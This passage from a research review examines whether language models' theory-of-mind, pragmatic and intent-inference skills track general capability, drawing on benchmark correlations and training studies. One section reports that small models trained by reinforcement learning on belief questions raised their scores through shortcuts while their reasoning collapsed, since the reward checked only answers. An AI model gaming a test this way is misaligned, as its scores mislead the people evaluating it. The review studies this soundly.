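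EQ-Bench 4 scores, the current version in late 2026, still broadly follow general capability. Across ten models, none from Google, the rank correlation between EQ-Bench 4 and the Intelligence Index is about 0.82, again calculated for this reference. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the index as a composite of nine evaluations of economically useful tasks.

The general index scores of these ten models range from 43 for Kimi K2.6, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored in June, to 61 for Claude Opus 5. Eight of the ten score at least 51, including Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis scored at 57 in July. The other two score 43 and 44, and two low scores like these can raise a correlation considerably. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. That range excludes zero, but the two measures could still vary a lot independently of each other.

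### Social IQa, the test that correlates with nothing

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, collected scores on 37 benchmarks. To deal with the problem of range, they based their main analysis on 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because they expected size to dominate the rankings otherwise. They then grouped benchmarks that ranked the models similarly.

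One of the benchmarks, Social IQa, pairs short everyday scenarios with multiple-choice questions about things like people's intentions, motivations and needs. Zan and colleagues had classed it as commonsense reasoning, along with HellaSwag, which uses everyday scenes, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. HellaSwag and PIQA ended up in the same group, but Social IQa had a rank correlation of only 0.2 with one and 0.058 with the other.

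The narrow range of model sizes can't fully explain the low correlation of 0.058, because the same sample produced high correlations between the two mathematics tests (0.855) and between two reading and knowledge tests (0.88). Sampling error can't explain it either. With 52 models, it could move a correlation near zero by almost 0.3 in either direction, which is too little to account for the gap between 0.058 and the others.

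Zan and colleagues conclude that abilities that go together in people can be nearly uncorrelated in language models. If Social IQa measures understanding of people well, differences in this understanding between small models have little to do with their common sense about objects and events. But Social IQa may be a poor test of such models. Its correlations with all other tests would also be low if its answers were ambiguous, or if some developers had trained on it and others hadn't. Checking whether it agrees with other social tests would help distinguish these explanations. A smaller study of eight models suggests that it doesn't.

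### Eight models, two benchmarks and several games

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models three kinds of test in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*. The models were from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Falcon families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each had to score above 70% on IFEval to be included, so all of them could follow explicit instructions reasonably well.

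The first kind of test was the large question-answering benchmark, represented by MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The second was a set of dialogue games:

- In Taboo, one player gets another to guess a word without using certain forbidden words.
- In the Reference Game, both players see the same three grids, possibly in a different order, and one player has to describe a particular grid so that the other can pick it out.
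- In Private/Shared, a customer gives information to a service agent, and after each turn a third party asks the customer what the agent already knows.
- They also used an image game and three versions of Wordle, in which a player has to guess a hidden word.

The third kind consisted of tests of separate cognitive abilities, including five social ones. The pragmatics test covers several skills, including understanding deceit, indirect speech, irony, metaphor and humour. The theory-of-mind questions come from SimpleToM, a set of short stories, and ask what a character is aware of. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and the model has to say whether Mary is likely to know. Other questions about the same stories ask what Mary will do, or whether what she did was reasonable. Momentè and colleagues treat these as a separate test of attribution and judgement, and the difference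 between stating a belief and using it matters for practical requests. The other two tests are Social IQa and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with a simple meaning. Eight models form 28 pairs. For each pair, one checks whether both tests put the same model ahead. If there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreements}-\text{disagreements}}{28}.$$

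| Social test | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatics | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Attribution and judgement | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Social IQa | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.04 |

The pragmatics test includes indirect speech and irony, so it is the test closest to working out what someone means. It ranked 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as MMLU, which tests academic knowledge. EQ-Bench, by contrast, had no statistically significant correlation with either question-answering benchmark, but it correlated almost perfectly with Private/Shared and at 0.62 with the Reference Game.

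Paech found a correlation of 0.97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU. That figure and the Kendall correlation of 0.36 are on different scales, but for normally distributed scores a Kendall correlation of 0.36 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of $\sin(0.36\,\pi/2)$, or about 0.54, which is close to the 0.56 among Paech's seven mid-scoring models. The two tests therefore seem nearly interchangeable in a sample that ranges from models that score near chance to GPT-4, but only moderately related among models that are all fairly competent.

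### Do the social tests agree with each other?

Momentè and colleagues report how each social test correlates with the benchmarks and games, but not how the social tests correlate with one another. Some of the missing correlations can still be calculated. Pragmatics and MMLU rank only one pair of models in a different order, so any third test's correlations with the two must differ by exactly 2/28, or 0.07. EQ-Bench correlates with MMLU at 0.36, so its correlation with pragmatics must be either 0.29 or 0.43. By the same reasoning, theory of mind correlates with pragmatics at either 0.21 or 0.36, and Social IQa at either −0.29 or −0.14.

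The EQ-Bench and Private/Shared rankings are identical apart from one tie, so EQ-Bench's correlation is either 0.29 or 0.36 with theory of mind and either 0 or −0.07 with Social IQa.

These tests do not correlate more with one another than with MMLU, as they should if they measured a single skill of understanding people that was separate from general capability. Among these eight models, a knowledge test was the best predictor of a pragmatics score, while the other social tests were moderate or poor predictors. This fits Bensinger's suggestion that working out what people mean may be a large number of different problems. It also fits the possibility that several of the tests are bad.

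### How much eight models can show

With eight models and no ties, a Kendall correlation has to reach 0.64 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means two tests must rank at least 23 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. EQ-Bench and MMLU ranked 19 pairs in the same order, so four more would have made their correlation significant. Finding that emotional intelligence correlates significantly only with games therefore does not prove that it is unrelated to the benchmarks. The full matrix also has 84 correlations, and about four would be expected to come out significant even if none of the tests were related.

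The correlation of 0.98 is too high to dismiss as chance, but it could reflect something other than social understanding. For EQ-Bench and the games, a model must write its answers in a required format. For pragmatics, theory of mind and Social IQa, Momentè and colleagues took the listed answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Their game scores also depend partly on the share of games a model managed to play. Skill at producing well-formed answers could therefore link EQ-Bench to the games. In support of this, IFEval correlated with all five games in the matrix, at 0.62 to 0.76, and a working-memory test that also required written answers correlated significantly only with games. But the explanation is incomplete, because a causal reasoning test with written answers correlated at 0.86 with BIG-Bench Hard, and the theory-of-mind test, which required no writing, correlated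 significantly with one game but with neither benchmark.

Another limitation is that the models had to answer directly, without first writing out their reasoning. Momentè and colleagues chose this to treat all the tests alike, and they acknowledge that other ways of prompting might help some abilities more than others. Working out who knows what in a story takes several steps, so writing out the reasoning might help with it more than with recognising irony. Models that reason at length before answering are now standard, and their scores could correlate quite differently. Momentè and colleagues also warn that tests inspired by human psychology may not measure the intended abilities in language models, and they call their conclusion about social skills and games speculative.

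Comparing two models is perhaps more persuasive than the correlations. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are nearly the same size and do about equally well on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but they perform very differently on Private/Shared, the image game and two of the Wordle versions. The question-answering benchmarks therefore fail to measure something that matters in dialogue games, which could be social understanding, staying consistent over many turns or following the rules.

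### Whether good play requires understanding the other player

Yudkowsky and Bensinger point out that outwitting people takes a model of them, so intent inference should be linked particularly strongly to strategic skill. Dialogue games seem like a natural place to look for this link, but they differ in how much understanding of the other player they require.

The Reference Game requires some social understanding. The partner may see the grids in a different order, so "the second one" is a bad description, and a good player has to think about what the partner will understand. In Private/Shared, the customer has to keep track of what the agent knows, although checking whether the information has come up in the conversation would probably be enough. A Taboo player can often succeed by defining the word well, which takes no knowledge of the particular partner. Wordle is mostly a puzzle about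 letters. Oddly, theory of mind's only clearly significant correlation was with a version of Wordle, at 0.69, which is a reason to interpret any single figure in the matrix carefully.

In all of these games, the players want the same outcome. In persuasion, bargaining and bluffing, their interests conflict, but a player can still sometimes do well without understanding the opponent. One example is matching pennies, a matrix game, meaning one in which a table of payoffs gives the result of every combination of choices. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, however skilled. But if the opponent chooses heads 70% of the time, a first player who notices this and always chooses heads gains an average of 0.4 points per round ($0.7-0.3$). A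 high score against predictable opponents is therefore evidence of inference, but breaking even against experts isn't, because random choices would do as well.

Negotiation varies in the same way. When two people haggle over a single price, one person's gain is the other's loss, and a fixed rule such as "start high and concede slowly" can work quite well. When there are several issues, both can gain. Suppose a buyer assigns 80 points to getting her preferred price and 20 to her preferred delivery date, while the seller assigns 20 to the price and 80 to the date. If they split the difference on both, each gets 50 points. If the buyer gets her price and the seller gets his date, each gets 80. To find this deal, at least one of them has to infer or ask what the other cares about.

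A good test of the link would therefore use opponents with different habits and hidden priorities, and would separately ask the model what it thinks the opponent wants. If inferring intent helps, models that answer better should also score higher in the game than other models with the same technical skill. A high game score alone can't establish this, because it could come from calculation, a good general rule or weak opponents. Momentè and colleagues used games that don't provide such evidence, and they left out one existing test of how well models understand intentions during a game because people have to mark the answers.

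### Inferring what a particular person likes

Most of these social tests are about fictional characters, but *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer real people's interests from records of the videos they liked, watched or skipped. The model names each interest and cites videos that support it. An interest counts as verified if the records for the relevant videos show, for example, at least two deliberate signs of approval, such as likes, or three long views, without too many signs of dislike. The score combines how accurate the model is about the interests it names with how many of the discoverable interests it finds.

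Across eight open models, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the models' instruction-following ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Most of that correlation came from the two weakest models, and among the other six it was −0.1. Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that a model needs to follow instructions well enough to do the task at all, but that following them better than that doesn't help.

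Six models may be too few to support that conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs have the same instruction-following rating, 1395, yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.9% and the smaller model 24.3%. Leaving out the smaller model raises the correlation among the remaining seven to 0.77. Fostiropoulos and colleagues also surveyed 593 of the users about their own interests. The eight models' agreement with those answers correlates at 0.66 with their instruction-following ratings, but at only 0.18 among the six stronger models. Both sets of correlations were calculated for this reference.

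The verified-interest score also depends heavily on whether a model cites enough evidence. Between 92% and 99% of the interests that failed verification lacked enough deliberate signs of approval among the cited videos, so a model could correctly guess that someone likes cooking and still fail because it cited one liked video instead of two. Knowing that someone likes cooking is also only a small part of knowing what they want when they ask for help with dinner.

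### Eleven people and the replies they wanted

Language models already outperform people on written tests of emotional intelligence. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* reports an average of 81% for models and 56% for people. Unlike a correlation, these averages show how well models perform, and they suggest that current models know a great deal about how people tend to feel. The models do much worse at predicting what a particular person wants from a conversation.

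*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) had 11 American adults hold 200 conversations with undisclosed language models on assigned topics. After each conversation, the participants went through it turn by turn, tagging their changes of mood, answering yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred, and writing the reply they would have liked. They then compared the original reply, a second one the model wrote knowing their preferences, and their own. Eleven other models, or later versions of the same ones, read the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers.

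Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* reports that model rankings differed sharply from one measure to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, but it was right only 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It came last at predicting the yes-or-no answers about what participants wanted. Mistral Large came first on those answers, with 82.7%, but was barely better than chance at choosing between replies, with 51.7%. Five of the 11 models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order from the participants.

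General capability doesn't seem to explain these results well. GPT-5.4 has far more technical skill than Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from 2024, but both did slightly worse than chance at matching the participants' rankings of the replies, with Kendall correlations of −0.135 and −0.127. Qwen was also among the leaders at identifying participants' goals for the conversation, a task close to inferring intent itself, while the much newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did comparatively poorly. Every model was 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points better at recognising what the original model had done than at predicting what the participant would have wanted.

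Lubrano and colleagues take the different rankings as evidence that emotional intelligence consists of separable capabilities. For some measures, noise is a simpler explanation. Which model made the prediction accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in one measure of emotion recognition, and when models differ so little, their ranking is mostly chance. The measure based on choosing between replies is more informative, because the model accounted for about 20% of the variation. Some results also look like artefacts. When a participant had been dissatisfied, the models had to identify what felt wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never got this right. Even a model with no insight should occasionally succeed by luck, so a score of zero probably reflects the format of its answers more than its ability.

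Opus models were the best at choosing between replies for seven of the eleven participants, but eleven people are too few to represent the public. The study also doesn't include a technical test, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation with general capability. It does show that a model can know how people usually feel without knowing what a particular person wants, and most of the older tests measure only knowledge of how people usually feel.

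### The same question in people

Psychologists have also asked whether understanding others is part of general intelligence in humans. In 2018, Thomas Coyle and colleagues reported that general intelligence, measured by scores on the ACT, a US college admission test, predicted only a limited part of the variance in theory-of-mind test scores. Paech notes that a close link between emotional intelligence and IQ is also contested. People who take the ACT are mostly applying to college, so a narrow range of ability may have lowered the correlations, as it does among language models of similar ability.

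Even a precise estimate of the correlation in people would be a poor guide to the correlation in language models. A child who struggles with mathematics still learns about people from years spent with family and friends. A model learns about both mathematics and people from text, and the same developer pays to improve both skills, so they may be more strongly correlated in models than in people.

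## Whether training in technical reasoning improves inference about minds

Researchers can train a model on mathematics, change nothing else, and test whether it also gets better at understanding people. The result could help decide whether the general factor reflects one ability behind all the scores (the deep reading) or separate skills that developers improve together (the contingent reading).

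If the deep reading is right, we can estimate how much intent inference should improve. In the hypothetical battery of four tests, mathematics had a factor loading of 0.89 and intent inference 0.56. Suppose training adds one standard deviation to a model's mathematics score purely by raising the shared ability. The model's intent score should then rise by 0.56/0.89, or 0.63 standard deviations, whereas on the contingent reading it should not change.

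Training reasoning models comes close to this experiment. A reasoning model writes out steps before it replies. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, but it is harder to apply to questions about what a person wants, because a program can't easily check the answers.

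### Chocolate in the wrong cupboard

Most of the experiments use false-belief tasks, in which someone acts on outdated information. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the version that psychologists gave to children in the early 1980s. Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The psychologists asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

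Higher-order tasks involve beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Anna and Ben both see the keys in a drawer. Ben goes outside, Anna moves the keys to a bowl, and Ben sees this through the window without Anna noticing. Ben believes the keys are in the bowl, but Anna thinks Ben believes they are in the drawer. A question about Ben's belief is first-order, and a question about what Anna thinks Ben believes is second-order. Some tests go up to the fourth order, with questions such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is.

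A model's correct answers to the best-known test stories are weak evidence that it can infer mental states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Maxi story and others like it are all over the internet with their answers, so most models have probably seen them in training.

### More thinking, lower scores

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers on three tests. HiToM has stories about people moving objects between containers, with questions up to the fourth order and 15 answers to choose from. ToMATO has questions about what speakers in a conversation think, feel or intend. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, and some of its questions are specifically about intentions.

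| Ordinary model → reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench | ToMBench, intentions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7% | 82.2 → 81.7% | 79.7 → 81.8% | 84.7 → 85.6% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7% | 82.2 → 79.2% | 79.7 → 80.3% | 84.7 → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9% | 78.2 → 74.9% | 76.3 → 80.1% | 83.8 → 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1% | 70.5 → 64.8% | 67.4 → 72.9% | 71.5 → 72.6% |
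| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0% | 73.2 → 71.4% | 75.4 → 77.5% | 82.4 → 81.8% |

The reasoning models won all five comparisons on ToMBench, lost all five on ToMATO, and won two of five on HiToM. The last column is the closest to intent inference, and the differences there were at most 2.3 percentage points in either direction. Every reasoning model did better on ToMBench's belief questions, by up to 17.7 points, but worse on ToMATO's intention questions, by 1.0 to 9.9 points. So reasoning seems to help with tracking who believes what, but there is no evidence in these results that it helps with inferring what people intend.

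Gong and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. When they removed the 15 answer options and had models name the container themselves, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex social problems, and that reasoning models tend to look for a way to justify one of the listed options instead of deducing the answer.

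A limit on output length may be a simpler explanation. Where a model's settings allowed it, Gong and colleagues capped its output at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At four or five characters per token, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster. Many of these errors could be replies that hit the limit before reaching an answer. This would explain why R1 scored only 19.6% on fourth-order questions, where V3 scored 60.8%. It might also explain why higher effort hurt o3's performance, if the cap applied to its hidden reasoning. The cap might also be why the models improved when Gong and colleagues cut the thinking short and made them answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM when they stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens, far better than with unrestricted thinking or none.

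The cap is a less convincing explanation for the ToMATO results, because long replies were less of a problem on that test. Changing the effort setting barely changed the scores, so extra reasoning seems to help little there.

### Small changes to familiar stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its thinking switched on and off. The models answered nearly every question about standard false-belief stories correctly. On stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing, Claude did equally well with and without thinking.

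On 14 questions that de Haan and colleagues wrote themselves, Claude's marks add up to 10 with thinking on and 7 with it off. The questions used small changes of a kind that had once caused GPT-3 to make mistakes. One question asked what Jake believes is inside a shoe box after he puts toys in it, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the label. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had packed the box. They gave half a mark for cases like this.

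The whole gap consists of half marks on six questions. That fits de Haan and colleagues' interpretation that reasoning makes a model more reliable at something it can already do. But they didn't mark the two conditions in quite the same way. They asked "why?" only when thinking was off, because when it was on they could read a summary of Claude's reasoning. A model that abandoned a correct answer when asked "why?" also got half a mark, and this could happen to Claude only with thinking off.

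Their interpretation also relies on earlier research in which reinforcement learning made models find correct answers more often, but only to problems that the untrained model could sometimes solve. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p=0.2$, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Training might raise $p$ to 0.9, which looks like a new ability when each model gets one attempt but a modest improvement when each gets ten. De Haan and colleagues suggest this comparison for theory of mind but didn't run it. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less to a user, since an assistant usually gets only one attempt at understanding a request.

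Reasoning did not help with every reworded story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu walks back in, he should see the flower straight away, but every model scored zero. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room, but the summary suggests that familiarity with the standard story is at least part of the problem.

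### How far the two studies disagree

The studies overlap very little, although their conclusions sound contradictory. DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model in both. Gong and colleagues' worst results come from long stories with deeply nested beliefs and a cap on output, while de Haan and colleagues' best results come from short stories with an unusual detail. On ordinary first-order questions about beliefs, both sets of results suggest that reasoning helps or makes no difference. Gong and colleagues say the problem with reasoning models is a poor strategy, not a lack of theory of mind, which is close to saying that reasoning affects reliability.

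Neither study isolates the effect of training in technical reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model but trained them differently in several ways, and OpenAI has not published enough to say how GPT-4o and o3 differ. Switching thinking on and off in Claude or Qwen3 is a cleaner comparison because the parameters stay the same. But the model has had its reasoning training in both modes, so this measures the effect of thinking before answering, not the effect of the training. A model could have learned a lot about people from its technical training and use that knowledge equally well in both modes.

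### When the character is right

De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's published benchmark results. On a reworded set of false-belief stories, GPT-4o scored 38.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 97.0% at high effort. The set also includes stories in which the character sees the object move and so has a true belief. On those, GPT-4o scored 80.5% and o1 only 49.0%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 99.5% on the false-belief questions and 28.5% on the true-belief ones. A model that always named the old location would score 100% and 0%, without understanding the characters at all. Averaging the two kinds of question gives 59.5% for GPT-4o, 73.0% for o1 and 64.0% for o3-mini, so the reasoning models' overall gain is much smaller than their gain on false-belief questions alone.

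Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 17 open models, using 192 versions of 12 stories. They varied whether the character saw the book being moved, and whether the question said the character "thinks" the book is in a certain place or "goes to get" it from there. Models trained for reasoning did better overall than base models, which have had only the initial training on text. But reasoning training made models worse on true beliefs, and on false beliefs when the question described an action.

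The word "thinks" seems to be part of the cause. People tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when Bo may not have gone, and "knows" otherwise, so a model can learn that "thinks" signals a mistake. Before any tuning, the largest OLMo 2 model answered 98% of false-belief questions correctly when they included "thinks", but only 35% of true-belief questions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had checked that the stories weren't in its training data, so it hadn't memorised the answers, although it had probably read many stories with the same plot.

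They scored each model by which location it rated more probable, so the models wrote nothing before answering. Their result therefore describes the training's effect on immediate answers, and writing out the steps might correct some of the errors. They also found that OLMo 2 began to beat chance on false beliefs about an eighth of the way through its initial training. This fits Carlsmith's view that models pick up human concepts from text, well before intensive training on mathematics.

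### What "some" means

A person who wants to move a dentist appointment usually has no false belief for the assistant to track, but the assistant still has to infer what they mean from what they chose to say. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how thinking affects this kind of inference in 40 open and seven closed models. These included fairly new models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

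Someone who hears "some boys play" will normally conclude that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that they all played would have said so. Logically, though, "some" is compatible with "all". Kou and colleagues asked models what the speaker believed and compared their answers with thinking on and off, or at high and low effort. In 30 of the 40 open models, thinking made literal readings of "some", "or" or both more common. The share of answers in which "some" meant "not all" fell by 51 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and by 21 for GPT-5.

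The researchers also stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" in the everyday sense of "some but not all" 36% of the time before it had written anything, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% by the end. It often reached the interpretation a listener would, then rejected it on logical grounds. An assistant that did this might take "some of the tests failed" to mean that all of them could have failed.

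Thinking had the opposite effect on interpreting meanings that depend on the situation. For example, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" implies no without stating it. With thinking on, Qwen3.8-27B was 10.5 points better at interpreting indirect answers like this. Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on a different set. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

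Neither reading of "some" is wrong, so the shift towards literal readings isn't simply a loss of skill. The shift also varied by model and question format. Thinking made DeepSeek-V4 less literal, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less literal on yes-or-no questions but slightly more literal when it had three options. Still, the same extra reasoning pushed two kinds of everyday inference in opposite directions within the same model. This makes it harder to defend treating intent inference as one skill, and supports Bensinger's suggestion that it may be many.

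### Training on mathematics alone

Kou and colleagues also compared two models released by the developers of OLMo 3, a base model and a version of it that had received reinforcement learning on mathematics and nothing else. This comes close to the ideal experiment because any difference between the two should come from that training.

| | Base model | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
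| "Some" read as "not all" | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| "Or" read as "not both" | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Indirect answers interpreted correctly | 67.0% | 67.7% |

The score on indirect answers barely moved, and they are the best measure here because they have a correct interpretation. Two other models, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B that developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, scored within about a point of that base. If technical training raised a single ability that also governs understanding people, these scores should have risen at least slightly.

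The evidence is limited, though. The OLMo scores varied by three or four points between repeated measurements, enough to hide a small gain. Kou and colleagues collected these answers without letting the models reason first, so they would miss an improvement that appears only when a model writes out its steps. If the training improved mathematics only slightly, a negligible gain elsewhere would also be unsurprising. The result is a reason to doubt that mathematics training much improves how models understand hints, but it doesn't prove that the training has no effect.

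A different kind of training did raise the score. After the developers trained the OLMo 3 base model to imitate written-out reasoning, it interpreted 76.8% of indirect answers correctly. The training examples probably covered much more than mathematics, so it's hard to know what caused the improvement.

Even technical skills don't always improve together. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in only some of them. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a model on logic problems raised its score on a logic test to about 97%, while training on other subjects mostly left its score at around 30%. If training in mathematics doesn't improve a model's understanding of hints, that is therefore weak evidence that social understanding is a special case, because transfer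 may be poor in general.

### Training on stories about beliefs

Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on theory of mind instead of technical reasoning (*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, 2025). They used 3,200 questions, none above the third order. After reinforcement learning, even the smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 86%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

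In the smaller models, the reasoning deteriorated as scores rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on HiToM rose from 41% to 79%, while its replies became 88% shorter. The smallest models often just repeated the final answer where the reasoning should have been. This is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. A correct answer in the required format earned 3 points, and a wrong one in that format earned −1. The model attempted each question 16 times, and the training compared each attempt's score with the average. If four attempts were right and twelve were wrong, all in the required format, the average would be 0, and the update would favour whatever the four correct attempts had in common, including a shortcut that happened to give the right answer.

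One of the 7-billion-parameter models kept reasoning at length. When GPT-4o-mini could read that reasoning with the conclusion removed, its score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77%. So the same training can teach a larger model a usable method but teach a smaller one something like a shortcut.

A simple trick would work on many of these stories. When asked where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is, a model could find the last moment when all four were in the room with the tangerine and name its location at that moment. In the example that Lu and colleagues print, this gives the correct answer, the blue pantry, without any reasoning about nested beliefs.

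Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found signs of something similar. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HiToM questions of the first three orders. It then scored 73% on first-order questions and 94% on fourth-order ones, which people find harder. A shortcut would explain this, because the more people a question names, the earlier they were last together, and the fewer places the object could have been by then.

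Researchers trained seven versions of a model on different mixtures of three theory-of-mind tests. The versions did very well on the tests they had trained on, but scored only between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, which none had trained on. Before this training, the model had scored 59.2% on OpenToM when told to reason step by step. Lu and colleagues did see improvement on a test left out of training, but that test, like the training tests, uses computer-generated stories about people moving objects between containers, so a shortcut learned in training could also work there.

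Lu and colleagues also tested mathematics and found that models trained on theory of mind by reinforcement learning did about as well as before on arithmetic word problems. Models trained to imitate correct answers alone scored as well or better on theory of mind, but their mathematics scores fell almost to zero. These models may have learned to answer without working through the problem, which would lower their arithmetic scores even if they kept the underlying knowledge. Whatever the cause, theory-of-mind scores can rise substantially without any improvement in mathematics.

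### Changing how models describe themselves

Social traits can also vary independently of one another. Developers often tune models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so one might expect this tuning to make models worse at understanding others.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, compared the behaviour of three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters with and without the effects of safety tuning. Without those effects, the models were significantly more inclined to describe themselves as conscious and sentient, and they rated chatbots' minds 2.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. Safety tuning also led the models to attribute less of a mind to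 animals than people do.

Tuning can change a model's statements about its own mind while leaving its ability to reason about people's minds roughly the same. The HiToM score was about 4 points lower without the effects of safety tuning. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), but a larger study might show that it is real. Claiming to be conscious is closer to a disposition than to an ability, so developers can change it without teaching the model anything new about people.

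## Inferring intent in practical requests, and acting on it

Most of the tests so far have involved reasoning about other people, such as predicting where Maxi will look for his chocolate. An assistant has to work out what its own user wants, often from a short message, and act on it. Researchers have begun to test this with requests that they have reworded, made vaguer or shortened. These tests are closer to what people use assistants for, but they mostly measure what a model does, and a model can understand a request and still handle it badly.

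### The same request in other words

To measure how close a model comes to their definition of intent comprehension, in which answers change with the intent but not with the wording, Kunievsky and Evans split the variation in its answers into three shares. Let $\tilde v$ be a numerical answer, rescaled to have variance 1, $I$ the intent and $p$ the prompt. Then

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[\tilde v\mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}}+\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(E[\tilde v\mid p]\mid I)\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(\tilde v\mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}}=1.$$

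The intent share is how much the average answer varies between intents. The wording share is how much answers vary between phrasings of the same intent, and the residual is how much they vary when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. A model that infers intent well should have a large intent share and almost no wording share.

One study used estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question came in 12 versions with different details, and each version in 10 wordings, produced by translating it through several languages and back into English. Five models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, gave about 1.8 million answers in total. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, both from the Llama family, and about 50% for the other three. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about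 as well as a Llama model with 70 billion, so size isn't the only factor.

The larger models were not better at ignoring the wording, though. Suppose a small model's shares are 20% intent, 2% wording and 78% residual, and a large model's are 50%, 10% and 40%. Intent then accounts for 91% of the variation that depends on the prompt in the small model and 83% in the large one. Kunievsky and Evans found this pattern too. Their index is the harmonic mean of this ratio and the intent share, which in this example is 0.33 for the small model and 0.63 for the large one. The large model scores higher because its answers are less random, which may have little to do with understanding people. When Kunievsky and Evans turned down the setting that controls randomness, the residual share fell, especially in the smaller models.

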